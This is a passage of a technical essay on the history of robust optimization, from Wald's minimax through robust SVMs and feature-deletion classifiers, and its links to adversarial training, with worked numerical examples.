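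Few researchers followed this up for more than two decades. In their 2011 survey, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis attribute the field's later growth to the work of Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others in the late 1990s, along with faster computers and interior point methods, which solve large convex problems quickly. They write that the theory developed largely as it did because researchers wanted problems that a computer could solve.

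In 1997 El Ghaoui and Lebret applied the idea to least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model. Least squares chooses weights x to make the length of the error vector, ‖Ax − b‖, as small as possible, where each row of A holds the measurements for one observation. Suppose that A may be wrong by any matrix Δ whose entries have squares that sum to at most ρ². The largest error is then:

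max over Δ of ‖(A + Δ)x − b‖ = ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖

The left side cannot be larger than the right side, because Δx has length at most ρ‖x‖. The two sides are equal when Δx has that length and points in the same direction as Ax − b. The extra term ρ‖x‖ is a form of regularization, which statisticians already used to keep a model from fitting noise. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, cite the result as a link between robust optimization and machine learning, and others later found similar results for classifiers. But the opponent in this problem has a single limit ρ for the whole data table and can concentrate the changes on a few observations, whereas adversarial training limits the change to each example separately.

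Between 1998 and 2000, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed the general theory of robust counterparts, with ellipsoids as the main kind of uncertainty set. Bertsimas and Sim introduced the budget set in *The Price of Robustness* in 2004. The budget set gives less conservative solutions than the box, but its counterpart is still a linear program, which helps in practice when some variables must be whole numbers.

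*Robust Optimization* (2009), by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, was the first comprehensive book on the subject, and Mądry and colleagues cite it. Its publisher calls robust optimization "still a relatively new approach" and describes the book as an account of a decade's research.

### Wald and robust control

By that description, the field began in the late 1990s, about half a century after Wald. In the introduction to their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also trace robust optimization to a handful of recent papers, some their own, and do not mention Wald. With the phrase "going back to Wald", Mądry and colleagues therefore connect two bodies of work that leading figures in robust optimization did not connect there.

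The 2002 survey presents control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, as an application area. One example is finding a feedback rule that keeps a system stable for every value of its uncertain coefficients. In an overview, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2008) again list robust linear control as a new application of their methods.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich puts the origin much earlier, arguing in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that a robust counterpart is Wald's model under another name. Maximin is the same rule as minimax, stated for gains instead of losses. Sniedovich considers a problem in which a decision x earns a payoff and must satisfy constraints in every state s. If breaking a constraint counts as a payoff of minus infinity, the worst payoff already accounts for the constraints, and the problem is to choose the x whose worst payoff is best. The conversion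 also works in reverse, because the worst payoff of x is the largest number v that satisfies v ≤ payoff(x, s) for every s.

According to Sniedovich, Wald's rule has been used to make optimization problems robust since at least the 1960s. His example is a 1966 chapter by Dorato and Drenick, *Optimality, Sensitivity, and Game Theory*, in a book on control theory. Control therefore looks more like a forerunner of robust optimization than a later application of it. He thinks progress since the mid-1990s has mainly been new algorithms for the robust counterparts of standard problems. He also quotes a 2015 paper by Ben-Tal and three co-authors that describes robust optimization as solving a min-max problem, but notes that some robust optimization models do not use a worst case.

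Sniedovich shows that the two models have the same form and that others had combined them before the 1990s, but not that Soyster, Ben-Tal or Nemirovski took the idea from Wald. The form is also older than Wald's work. Sniedovich cites James Joseph Sylvester's 1857 problem of finding the smallest circle that encloses a set of points, which minimizes a largest distance without any uncertainty. He finds an even earlier minimax principle, for measurement errors, in the work of Johann Heinrich Lambert, who died in 1777 and admitted that he had no general method for using it.

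### When the inner maximum has an exact formula

Sniedovich's conversion also turns adversarial training into a robust counterpart. Let v_i stand for the worst-case loss on training example i. The min-max objective is then equivalent to this problem:

min over θ and v of the average of the v_i, subject to L(θ, x_i + δ, y_i) ≤ v_i for every δ in S and every i

Each example contributes one uncertain constraint. Whether the inner maximum can be replaced exactly by something easier depends on the form of that constraint. Three conditions are typically sufficient:

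1. The constraint function is convex in the decision. Its maximum over the uncertain data is then convex too, because the largest of several convex functions is convex.
2. The function is concave in the uncertain data. Under mild technical conditions, duality then provides a minimization problem with the same value as the inner maximum.
3. The uncertainty set is convex and has a short description, such as a list of linear inequalities.

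A linear constraint is both convex and concave, so it meets the first two conditions automatically. Nonlinear constraints that are concave in the data have an analogous formula, the Fenchel robust counterpart. The lecture notes *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization* give tables of such formulas, taken from a 2015 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues.

The second condition fails easily. If the constraint contains a sum of squares of expressions that are linear in the data, the function is convex in the data, and its maximum over a box lies at a corner. The number of corners doubles with each uncertain number, so a box with 784 uncertain numbers has about 10²³⁶ corners. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that the robust counterpart of a convex quadratic constraint can be NP-hard even for a box, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

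Concavity is not necessary. The same quadratic constraint has an exact counterpart, a semidefinite program, when the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid. If the set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with few enough corners to list, a constraint that is convex in the data holds across the whole set if it holds at every corner.

For the hard cases, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend a conservative approximation. Every decision that satisfies it must be robust, but some robust decisions may not satisfy it. They measure how conservative it is by a factor α. Any decision that the approximation excludes would not be robust if the uncertainty set were α times larger. For convex quadratic constraints with a box uncertainty set, they give an approximation with α at most π/2, about 1.57. For intersections of ellipsoids, α stays below 6.1 unless the description of the set is enormous.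 They consider a modest factor acceptable because engineers usually know the size of the uncertainty only roughly.

The loss of a neural network meets neither of the first two conditions, so adversarial training is one of the hard cases. However, its usual approximation, gradient search, errs in the opposite direction and may accept a network that is not robust.

### Choosing the size of the set

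Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider the box too cautious when the errors are random, because many independent errors are very unlikely to take their worst values at the same time. They start from the probability that a constraint fails. If the errors are independent and average zero, and error j has standard deviation r_j, the left side of the constraint has the following standard deviation:

√(r₁²x₁² + … + r_n²x_n²)

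This is the term that the ellipsoid adds. They multiply it by a safety factor Ω, which is the same as making the ellipsoid Ω times larger:

ā·x + Ω√(r₁²x₁² + … + r_n²x_n²) ≤ b

For normally distributed errors, a decision that satisfies this inequality violates the original constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). With Ω = 5.24 the probability is below one in a million, and with Ω = 9.6 it is below 10⁻²⁰. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound when the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed r_j.

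The ellipsoid in the factory example has Ω = 1, which gives a weak guarantee. If the two errors are normal with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, a plan that just meets the limit under this ellipsoid still has a 16% chance of exceeding 12 hours.

With only two coefficients, the choice of set makes little difference. Suppose instead a plan has 400 uncertain coefficients, each of which can add at most 0.1 hours. The factory must keep 40 hours in reserve to withstand the box. With Ω = 5.24, the ellipsoid requires 5.24 × 0.1 × √400, or about 10.5 hours, and the chance of running over is about one in a million. The reserve for the box grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, while that for the ellipsoid grows only with its square root.

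This ellipsoid probably does not contain the true coefficients. If the 400 errors are normal and we measure each one in standard deviations, the vector of errors typically has a length of about 20, far outside an ellipsoid of radius 5.24. The constraint still holds with near certainty because it depends on only one combination of the errors.

Bertsimas and Sim found a similar guarantee for the budget set. If the errors are independent, symmetric and no larger than their radii, the chance that the constraint fails is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. In the 400-coefficient example, Γ = 105 limits this chance to about one in a million, and the reserve is again 10.5 hours.

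This bound is less useful for a plan in which most variables are zero. If 20 of the 400 variables are nonzero, a budget of 105 lets all 20 coefficients deviate, so the budget set requires the same reserve as the box, 2 hours. The ellipsoid alone requires more, about 2.3 hours. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's theory also covers intersections, and the intersection of the ellipsoid and the box never requires a larger reserve than either set alone.

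Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn against relying on these guarantees without strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare. In their 2009 textbook's chapter on chance constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability, Ben-Tal and colleagues discuss how to specify an uncertainty set.

### The price of robustness

A robust decision usually does worse than the nominal one if the nominal data turn out to be correct. Bertsimas and Sim called this loss the price of robustness. In the factory example, it is the 9% to 13% of production that the factory gives up.

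The loss in objective value is often much smaller in the examples that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report. Protecting the solutions of the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. They also designed a truss, a frame of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under a given load. The uncertainty set included small unplanned loads of up to a tenth the size of the given load, and under some of the loads in the set the optimal truss could bend more than 3,000 times as much. The robust truss bent only 0.24% more than the optimal one under the given load, and hardly more than that under any load in the set.

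Robustness reduced performance more in the antenna problem. With no errors in the weights, the unwanted signal rose from 0.018 in the nominal design to 0.065 in the design for the ellipsoid and 0.110 in the design for the box. Both robust designs were made for errors of 0.1%, but they still worked with errors of 2%. In simulations with these larger errors, the box design always stayed within the required range in the wanted directions, and the ellipsoid design left it by at most 0.009.

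Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose these engineering examples to persuade readers that the method is worthwhile, so they are not a fair sample of all problems. Robustness worsens the objective only slightly when some decision is almost as good as the nominal optimum and much less sensitive to errors, as in the truss example. Such a decision may not exist.

### The norm ball of adversarial training

In adversarial training, the perturbation set is usually a norm ball, which contains every perturbation of norm at most ε. With the maximum norm, the ball is a box with the same radius for every pixel. As Anderson and colleagues explain, researchers usually keep ε very small so that a person would not notice the change. They do not estimate it from camera noise or the errors in a set of images.

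A set calibrated to random noise would give poor protection against an attacker. For the earlier linear digit classifier, an attacker can raise the score by 78.4, but the ellipsoid with Ω = 5.24 allows for a rise of only about 14.7. If the pixel changes are independent and random, a larger rise has roughly one chance in a million. The ellipsoid allows for a smaller rise than the box only because independent errors tend to cancel. An attacker chooses all the changes together so that none cancel. The box, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found too pessimistic for random errors, therefore describes an attacker well.

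The change of purpose has drawbacks. An engineer who uses Ω = 5.24 and has the right model of the errors can state how likely a constraint is to fail, but the radius ε gives no such probability. The engineer can also correct the radii by measuring more units, whereas past images cannot show how large a future attacker's perturbations will be. Finally, the engineer can give well-measured coefficients smaller radii than doubtful ones, while the usual norm ball treats a pixel in an empty corner of an image the same as one in the middle of a digit.

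The probability of failure may be the wrong criterion when an attacker can cause the failure at will. The perturbation set then serves more to limit what the attacker may do than to estimate which perturbations are likely. It allows only changes that leave the original label correct.

Sniedovich argues that anyone who studies the worst case within a neighbourhood of a nominal value must explain why the neighbourhood has that centre and that size. In adversarial training, the centre is easy to defend because the unaltered image is known exactly and is the attacker's starting point, but the size is harder to justify. On MNIST, ε must be below 0.5 to rule out the earlier grey-image attack. Mądry and colleagues' value of 0.3 still produces changes that a viewer can easily see, so its justification has to be that people can still read the digits, which an experimenter could test by asking them.

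Instead of choosing ε in advance, one can compute the largest neighbourhood in which a decision still works. Sniedovich calls its size the radius of stability and cites uses of the idea from as early as 1957. For a classifier, this radius is the distance from an image to the nearest input that receives a different label. Someone must still decide what radius is large enough, and the answer depends on the norm.

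No norm matches human perception closely. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, which puts the shifted image far outside a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also describe a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which people still recognise but a network may not. The stickers are visible, so a ball small enough to contain only imperceptible changes excludes this one.

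## Robust classifiers before 2013 and the exactly solved inner problem

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula, whereas neural networks make adversarial training a hard case of robust optimization. Researchers were training classifiers with such formulas by 2003, fourteen years before Mądry and colleagues applied the min-max objective to deep networks. Some of these early researchers, including El Ghaoui, came directly from robust optimization.

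### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

Suppose the label y is either 1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. The margin of an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Many common losses are decreasing functions φ of the margin. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero once the margin reaches 1. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is cross-entropy for two classes.

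A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Since φ is decreasing, the largest loss occurs at the smallest margin. As in the earlier digit example, an attacker who may change every feature by at most ε can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the absolute-sum norm of the weights. With ‖δ‖∞ for the maximum norm of δ, this gives:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of φ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = φ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁)

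If the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), their absolute values sum to 3.5. For an example with label 1 and margin 1, the worst perturbation lowers the first and third features and raises the second.

| ε | Worst margin | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.72 |

An attacker can cause an error once ε exceeds 1/3.5, or about 0.29, so an attack with ε = 0.2 can't cause an error, but one with ε = 0.3 can. In general, a correctly classified example's margin divided by ‖w‖₁ is its distance from the decision boundary in the maximum norm.

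For other norms, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖₁. The Euclidean length of w is about 2.29, so a Euclidean limit of 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.3 × 2.29, leaving 0.31. Under an absolute-sum limit of 0.3, the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, which leaves a margin of 0.4.

Substituting the formula into the min-max objective leaves a minimization problem without any δ:

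min over w and b of the average of φ(y_i(w·x_i + b) − ε‖w‖₁)

This problem is convex if φ is convex. With the hinge loss, it becomes a linear program once extra variables replace the absolute values, as in the factory example with a box. Solving it doesn't require alternating between finding attacks and training on them. The direct method that Balcan and colleagues recommend for their linear game relies on the same substitution.

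### Support vector machines and bounded errors

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) traces it to a 1992 paper by Boser and colleagues and a 1963 paper by Vapnik and Lerner. If a hyperplane (the equivalent of a straight line in many dimensions) can separate the training examples, the SVM minimizes the Euclidean length of the weight vector w while keeping every margin at 1 or more.

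El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, interprets maximum-margin classification as a robust problem. Each training example is surrounded by a sphere of radius ρ, and the goal is to find the largest ρ at which a hyperplane with normal vector w separates the two classes of spheres. By the dual-norm formula, a sphere lies entirely on the correct side if its example's margin is at least ρ‖w‖₂. When the smallest margin is 1, the largest possible ρ is 1/‖w‖₂, so the shortest w gives the largest spheres. If cubes replace the spheres, the quantity to minimize is ‖w‖₁, and the problem becomes a linear program.

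The ordinary SVM therefore already computed a robust classifier, although researchers usually explained its success differently. According to Xu and colleagues, the standard explanation was that penalizing w limits the classifier's complexity and so prevents it from fitting noise. In El Ghaoui's version, the calculation also produces the radius, as with the radius of stability.

El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis fixed the perturbation set in a 2003 report on classification with interval data, which Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, describes. They assume that feature j of example i lies within ρσ_ij of its recorded value and minimize the sum of the worst-case hinge losses:

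sum over i of max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + ρ(σ_i1|w_1| + … + σ_in|w_n|))

If every σ_ij is 1 and ρ = ε, this is the min-max objective of adversarial training for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, except that it sums the losses instead of averaging them. The same report also covers the logistic loss. The complete objective, with a separate worst case for each example, therefore existed for linear models by 2003. Its perturbation set could also give each feature its own radius, unlike the usual norm ball.

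Trafalis and his co-authors developed a similar method for SVMs. In *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, Trafalis and Gilbert (2006) study training on data subject to bounded perturbations. Santosa describes earlier work by Trafalis and Alwazzi in which each example may lie anywhere in a sphere of radius r. Their constraint subtracts r times the length of w from the margin, as in the dual-norm formula.

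Santosa's own "robust SVM" adds this term instead of subtracting it. The constraint then holds if a single point of the sphere satisfies it, so training assumes the most favourable perturbation. Santosa chose this sign hoping that a wider gap between the classes would lower the error on new data. The gap does grow by 2r, whereas the Trafalis–Alwazzi version shrinks it by 2r. However, the resulting classifier has no worst-case guarantee, and the changed sign makes the problem nonconvex. A classifier from this period with "robust" in its name therefore doesn't necessarily minimize a worst case.

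### Worst cases over distributions

A different line of work stayed closer to Wald. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, assume that only the mean and covariance matrix of each class are known, as do Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) in a longer account, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The opponent may choose any distribution with the given mean and covariance for each class, and the classifier minimizes the largest probability of an error.

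Lanckriet and colleagues remove the maximum with a theorem that Isii proved in 1963 and Bertsimas and Sethuraman later extended. For a fixed linear classifier, if a class's mean score is d standard deviations from the threshold, the largest possible probability of an error is 1/(1 + d²).

For example, suppose the scores of the positive class have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the threshold is 0. Then d = 2, and the largest error probability is 1/5. A distribution that puts 20% of the scores at 0 and 80% at 1.25 has this mean and standard deviation and reaches the bound, if a score exactly at the threshold counts as an error. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give an error probability of about 2.3%.

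The best classifier makes d equal for the two classes and as large as possible. Finding it means solving a second-order cone program, a convex problem that takes about as much computation as training an SVM.

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on five standard data sets, averaging over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. On the ionosphere data, their linear classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 63.3% and a test accuracy of 85.4%. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows a curved boundary, the figures were 89.9% and 93.0%. On the Pima diabetes data, the linear classifier had a test accuracy of 73.8%, but its guarantee was only 31.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Test accuracy was above the guarantee in every case and comparable to that of SVMs.

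These guarantees hold only if the means and covariances are correct, and the experiments used estimates. El Ghaoui's slides extend the method to allow for errors in both. Allowing for errors in the covariances has the same effect as regularization, because the worst case adds a constant to the variance of every feature. An error of up to ν standard deviations in the means reduces d by ν. In the example, ν = 0.5 raises the largest error probability from 20% to about 31%.

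*Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, by Kim, Magnani and Boyd, also takes the worst case over means and covariances. Their criterion is the Fisher ratio, the squared difference between the classes' mean scores divided by the sum of the scores' variances. The ratio is not concave in w, so the usual minimax theorems don't apply, but they prove that a saddle point exists and that convex optimization can find it. They also identify their problem as a special case of robust matched filtering, which engineers studied in the 1980s.

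In tests on two standard data sets, their robust classifier was substantially more accurate than the ordinary one when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. This is expected if the uncertainty comes from estimating means and covariances, because more data improve those estimates. More data don't reduce an attacker's ability to alter a new input.

Like Wald's Nature, the opponent in these two methods chooses a distribution and never alters an individual example. The methods use the same min-max criterion as adversarial training but do not define a set of allowed changes to an input.

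### Deleting features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied classifiers that rely on a few features which may later disappear. A camera pixel may stop working, or spammers may stop using a word such as "hurricane" that identified their messages during training. Globerson and Roweis describe the problem as a game in which an opponent who knows the classifier sets K features of each example to zero.

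The worst deletion is easy to find for a linear classifier. Each feature contributes y w_j x_j to the margin, and the opponent deletes the K features with the largest contributions. With w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.8), y = 1 and b = 0, the contributions are 1, −0.4 and 0.4, which add up to a margin of 1. Deleting the first feature reduces the margin to 0, and deleting the third as well reduces it to −0.4.

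This rule requires sorting the contributions, and the order changes with w. To get an optimization problem for w, Globerson and Roweis replace the maximum with its dual, which has the same form as the dual for the budget set in robust optimization, with K in place of Γ. They don't cite Bertsimas and Sim's paper on the budget set, but they cite the 2003 report on interval data as related work. Robust optimization's influence on their method is therefore documented, though they may have invented the budget set independently.

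The result is a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. It has about one variable for each feature of each example, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for around a thousand examples with a thousand features. They trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, with 50 examples of each digit, and deleted up to 150 randomly chosen pixels from the test images. Their classifier's error rose more slowly than an SVM's. When they deleted 50 pixels from images of 4s and 7s, training with K = 25 gave the best results, probably because deleting random pixels does less damage than deleting the most damaging ones.

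They also show three digits from which the opponent has removed the 50 most damaging pixels. Each altered digit looks more like the other digit in its pair, for instance a five that looks more like a three. These worst-case changes to particular images were computed seven years before deep-learning researchers began to study adversarial examples, but a person can easily see them.

Globerson and Roweis also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from every example. This opponent is weaker, but its best deletion is harder to find. When the deletions can differ between examples, the opponent only has to sort each example's features separately. A shared deletion has to balance its effects on all the examples, and the total hinge loss is not linear in the choice of features. For 784 pixels and K = 10, there are about 2 × 10²² possible choices. Adversarial training uses a separate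 maximum for each example, which is thus both a better model of an attacker and easier to compute.

In 2007 Globerson, Roweis, Teo and Smola extended the approach to invariances, changes that should not affect the label, such as a slight rotation of a digit. Their method uses the largest loss over a set of transformed copies of each example. This maximum is convex in w for any set of transformations. The solver repeatedly finds the worst copy for the current classifier and adds it to the problem. This requires a way to search the transformations, but not a formula for the maximum.

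Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, gave each feature a value and let the opponent delete any features whose total value is at most N. Written directly, their linear program has one constraint for every possible deletion from every example, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of features. Duality reduces it to a program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The reduction is exact if every feature has value 0 or 1; otherwise it gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

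Their first, illustrative experiment used artificial data. They generated 1,000 linearly separable examples with 20 features each, then flipped each label with probability 0.2. A classifier using only these features could therefore achieve an error rate of about 20% at best. They then added two exact copies of the label as features, and used half the examples for training and half for testing. They assigned a value of 1 to each of the 20 ordinary features and 10 to each copy, so N = 20 allowed the opponent to delete both copies.

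With one copy missing from the test data, neither the SVM nor the robust classifier made any errors. With both missing, the SVM's error rate rose to 0.477 ± 0.004 over 100 repetitions, which is close to guessing, because it had put almost all of its weight on the two copies. The robust classifier's error rate was 0.22 ± 0.002, close to the best possible. The test favours the robust method, since Dekel and Shamir gave it advance information about which features were the most valuable. But their methods also made fewer errors than the SVM in tests on spam and MNIST data, in which an opponent removed the most useful features from each test example.

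The linear program became large in these tests. Ten thousand MNIST images would require nearly eight million variables. Dekel and Shamir split the training data into parts, trained a classifier on each part and averaged the weights. They also proposed a second algorithm, which processes one example at a time:

1. Find the deletion that causes the largest hinge loss for the current classifier on the next example.
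2. If the loss is positive, take one step of fixed size to improve the classifier on the features that remain.
3. Return any weight that has left the range from −C to C to the nearest end of the range.

After one pass through the data, the algorithm averages all the classifiers it has produced. Steps 1 and 2 have the same structure as a round of modern adversarial training, with a search for the worst change followed by a small gradient step on the changed example. This alternating procedure thus existed for a linear model by 2008. With high probability, the averaged classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The proof of this guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the weights, so it doesn't extend to neural networks.

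Training against Dekel and Shamir's opponent, which can delete features, favours classifiers that spread their weight over many features, whereas training against an opponent limited by the maximum norm does not. Suppose 100 features all equal the label. One classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, and another puts 0.01 on each of the 100. Both have a margin of 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 1, so they are equally robust when every feature may change by up to ε. But if an opponent can delete one feature, the first classifier's margin can fall to 0, while the second's falls only to 0.99. If the features differ in strength, training against the maximum-norm opponent favours putting the weight on the strongest. A classifier that is robust to one perturbation set may therefore be fragile under another.

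### Shared and separate budgets

Most SVMs minimize the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty c‖w‖. Xu and colleagues asked what perturbation set would produce exactly this objective. They found that the opponent must have a single budget for the whole training set, so that the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c:

max over ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c of the total hinge loss = total hinge loss without perturbations + c‖w‖*

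Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w. Lowering an example's margin by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most one unit, so a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖*. The opponent reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because that example's loss rises at the full rate from the start. Xu and colleagues assume that no hyperplane separates the training data, so such an example always exists.

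When each example has its own budget, the penalty moves inside the loss. The table shows three examples with different margins. It uses the earlier weights, for which a maximum-norm change of 0.2 can lower a margin by up to 0.7.

| Original margin | Hinge loss, no attack | Shared budget of 0.2 | Budget of 0.2 for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
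| Total | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The shared budget adds exactly 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The separate budgets add 0.7 for the third example, 0.3 for the second and nothing for the first, whose margin is large enough to absorb the change. Without the third example, the shared budget could add at most 0.3, and the penalty of 0.7 would overstate the worst case. For separable data, the usual penalty is only an upper bound on the worst case.

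Xu and colleagues criticize earlier robust classifiers for giving each example a separate perturbation budget. The smallest separate-budget set that contains their shared-budget set allows every example the full budget c, so the penalty can be as large as n times c‖w‖*. They consider this far too cautious when the perturbations are noise, and cite experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert in which an ordinary SVM often outperformed a robust one under such noise.

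Their criticism doesn't apply to an attacker who alters inputs after training, because changing one image doesn't limit how the attacker can change another. The same was true of the box in robust optimization. Adversarial training therefore differs from ordinary regularization even for a linear model. Its penalty disappears for an example with a large enough margin, whereas an ordinary SVM's penalty remains however large the margins are.

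The main methods of the period differ as follows.

| Work | What may vary | How the maximum disappears | Problem left to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanckriet and colleagues | Distribution of each class, with fixed mean and covariance | Formula for the largest error probability | Second-order cone program |
| El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis | Every feature of every example, within an interval | Absolute values of the weights | Linear program |
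| Trafalis and Gilbert | Each example, within a bounded distance | Norm of the weights | Linear or second-order cone program |
| Globerson and Roweis | K features of each example, set to zero | Duality | Quadratic program |
| Teo and colleagues | Transformed copies of each example | Repeated search for the worst copy | Convex problem that grows with each search |
| Dekel and Shamir | Features of each example up to a total value, set to zero | Duality | Linear program |
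| Xu and colleagues | All examples, with one shared budget | Dual norm of the weights | Regularized SVM |

Xu and colleagues also use robustness to explain why SVMs work on new data. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and pair test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within distance c. The worst-case loss on the training set then bounds the loss on the paired test examples. As both sets grow, the share of unpaired examples approaches zero.

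This proof requires an enormous amount of data when there are many features. It divides the input space into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within distance c, and requires many more examples than cells. For images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, and c = 1 in the Euclidean norm, there are more than 10¹¹³⁴ cells. The result therefore describes what happens in the limit of unlimited data and cannot explain performance on a real set of images.

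The same paper extends the equivalence to kernel classifiers, which map each input x to a point Φ(x) in another space, often with infinitely many dimensions, and apply a linear classifier there. The dual-norm formula is exact for perturbations of Φ(x), but an attacker can only change x, so Xu and colleagues bound how far Φ(x) can move for a given change in x. With a Gaussian kernel of width s, changing x by a Euclidean distance of 0.1s moves Φ(x) by just under 0.1, so the margin falls by less than 0.1 times the length of w in the new space. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the worst loss. The true fall in the margin may be much smaller, because most points near Φ(x) do not correspond to any input.

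### Noise and input-gradient penalties

Neural-network researchers had already connected perturbations with regularization, but they mostly used random perturbations. Xu and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop as an earlier such result outside classification. Bishop showed that training with small random noise on the inputs is approximately the same as adding a penalty to the loss.

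For linear regression with squared error, the equivalence between adding noise and regularization is exact. Let r be the error w·x + b − y on an example, where y is now a number to predict. Adding independent noise with mean zero and variance s² to every feature makes the average squared error r² + s²‖w‖₂², where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The second term is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard form of regularization. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can raise the squared error to (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)².

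With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and r = 1, uniform random noise between −0.2 and 0.2 raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.07. An attacker with ε = 0.2 raises it to 2.89. The attacker changes the prediction in proportion to ε, while the noise raises the average squared error only in proportion to its variance. Training with small noise therefore gives much less protection than training against the worst case within the same limit.

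In a neural network, the effect of a small change to the input depends on the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which takes the place of w. Bishop's approximation penalizes the squared length of this gradient. In the early 1990s, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had proposed a related penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They called their method double backpropagation because training computes the gradient of an expression that contains a gradient. They aimed to improve accuracy on new examples, not to resist an attacker.

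The dual norm connects such penalties to adversarial training. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately the inner product of its input gradient g with δ. The largest value of this product over a maximum-norm ball is ε‖g‖₁, which gives:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁

FGSM uses the perturbation that attains this approximate maximum. Drucker and LeCun's penalty uses the squared Euclidean length of the gradient, so it is similar but not identical to this expression.

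The approximation gets worse as ε grows, even for a linear classifier. In the first example, the logistic loss is 0.31 and the absolute-sum norm of its input gradient is 0.94. For ε = 0.2, the approximation gives a worst loss of 0.50, but the true value is 0.55. For ε = 0.3, it gives 0.60, but the true value is 0.72. The logistic loss curves upwards as the margin falls, so the linear approximation always underestimates the worst loss.

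In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez put input-gradient penalties to a new use, as a defence against adversarial examples. They knew the method from Drucker and LeCun, whom they credited.

### Recent work on the linear case

After adversarial training became common for deep networks, researchers returned to linear models because the exact formula makes them easier to analyse. In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues studied linear regression with the worst-case squared error (|r| + ε‖w‖*)². They found that when a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a small enough ε fits the training data perfectly, using the weights with the smallest dual norm that can do so.

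A single training example shows how this happens. Let x = (1, 2) and y = 4, with no constant term, and let an attacker change each feature by at most ε. Training minimizes |4 − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁. For a prediction t between 0 and 4, ‖w‖₁ is smallest when only the second feature is used, with weight t/2, so the objective becomes 4 − t + εt/2. For every ε below 2, this sum decreases as t increases to 4, so the solution is w = (0, 2). For ε above 2, the sum increases with t, so the solution is w = (0, 0).

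The lasso, a standard method, instead adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error. In the same example it predicts 4 − λ/4 for λ up to 16, so any positive penalty worsens the fit to the training data. Adversarial training and the lasso both penalize the absolute-sum norm and can set many weights to zero, but their solutions differ because adversarial training puts the penalty inside the square and the lasso puts it outside.

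The perfect fit also limits adversarial training in such models. As long as ε stays below the threshold, raising it does not change the weights, so training with a larger ε adds no robustness.

In 2025 Tanner, Vilucchio, Loureiro and Krzakala analysed linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of features and examples both grow in a fixed ratio. They derived exact descriptions of the classifier that adversarial training produces. They found that some directions in the data can be defended without losing accuracy, while others involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

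### Where the exact formula fails

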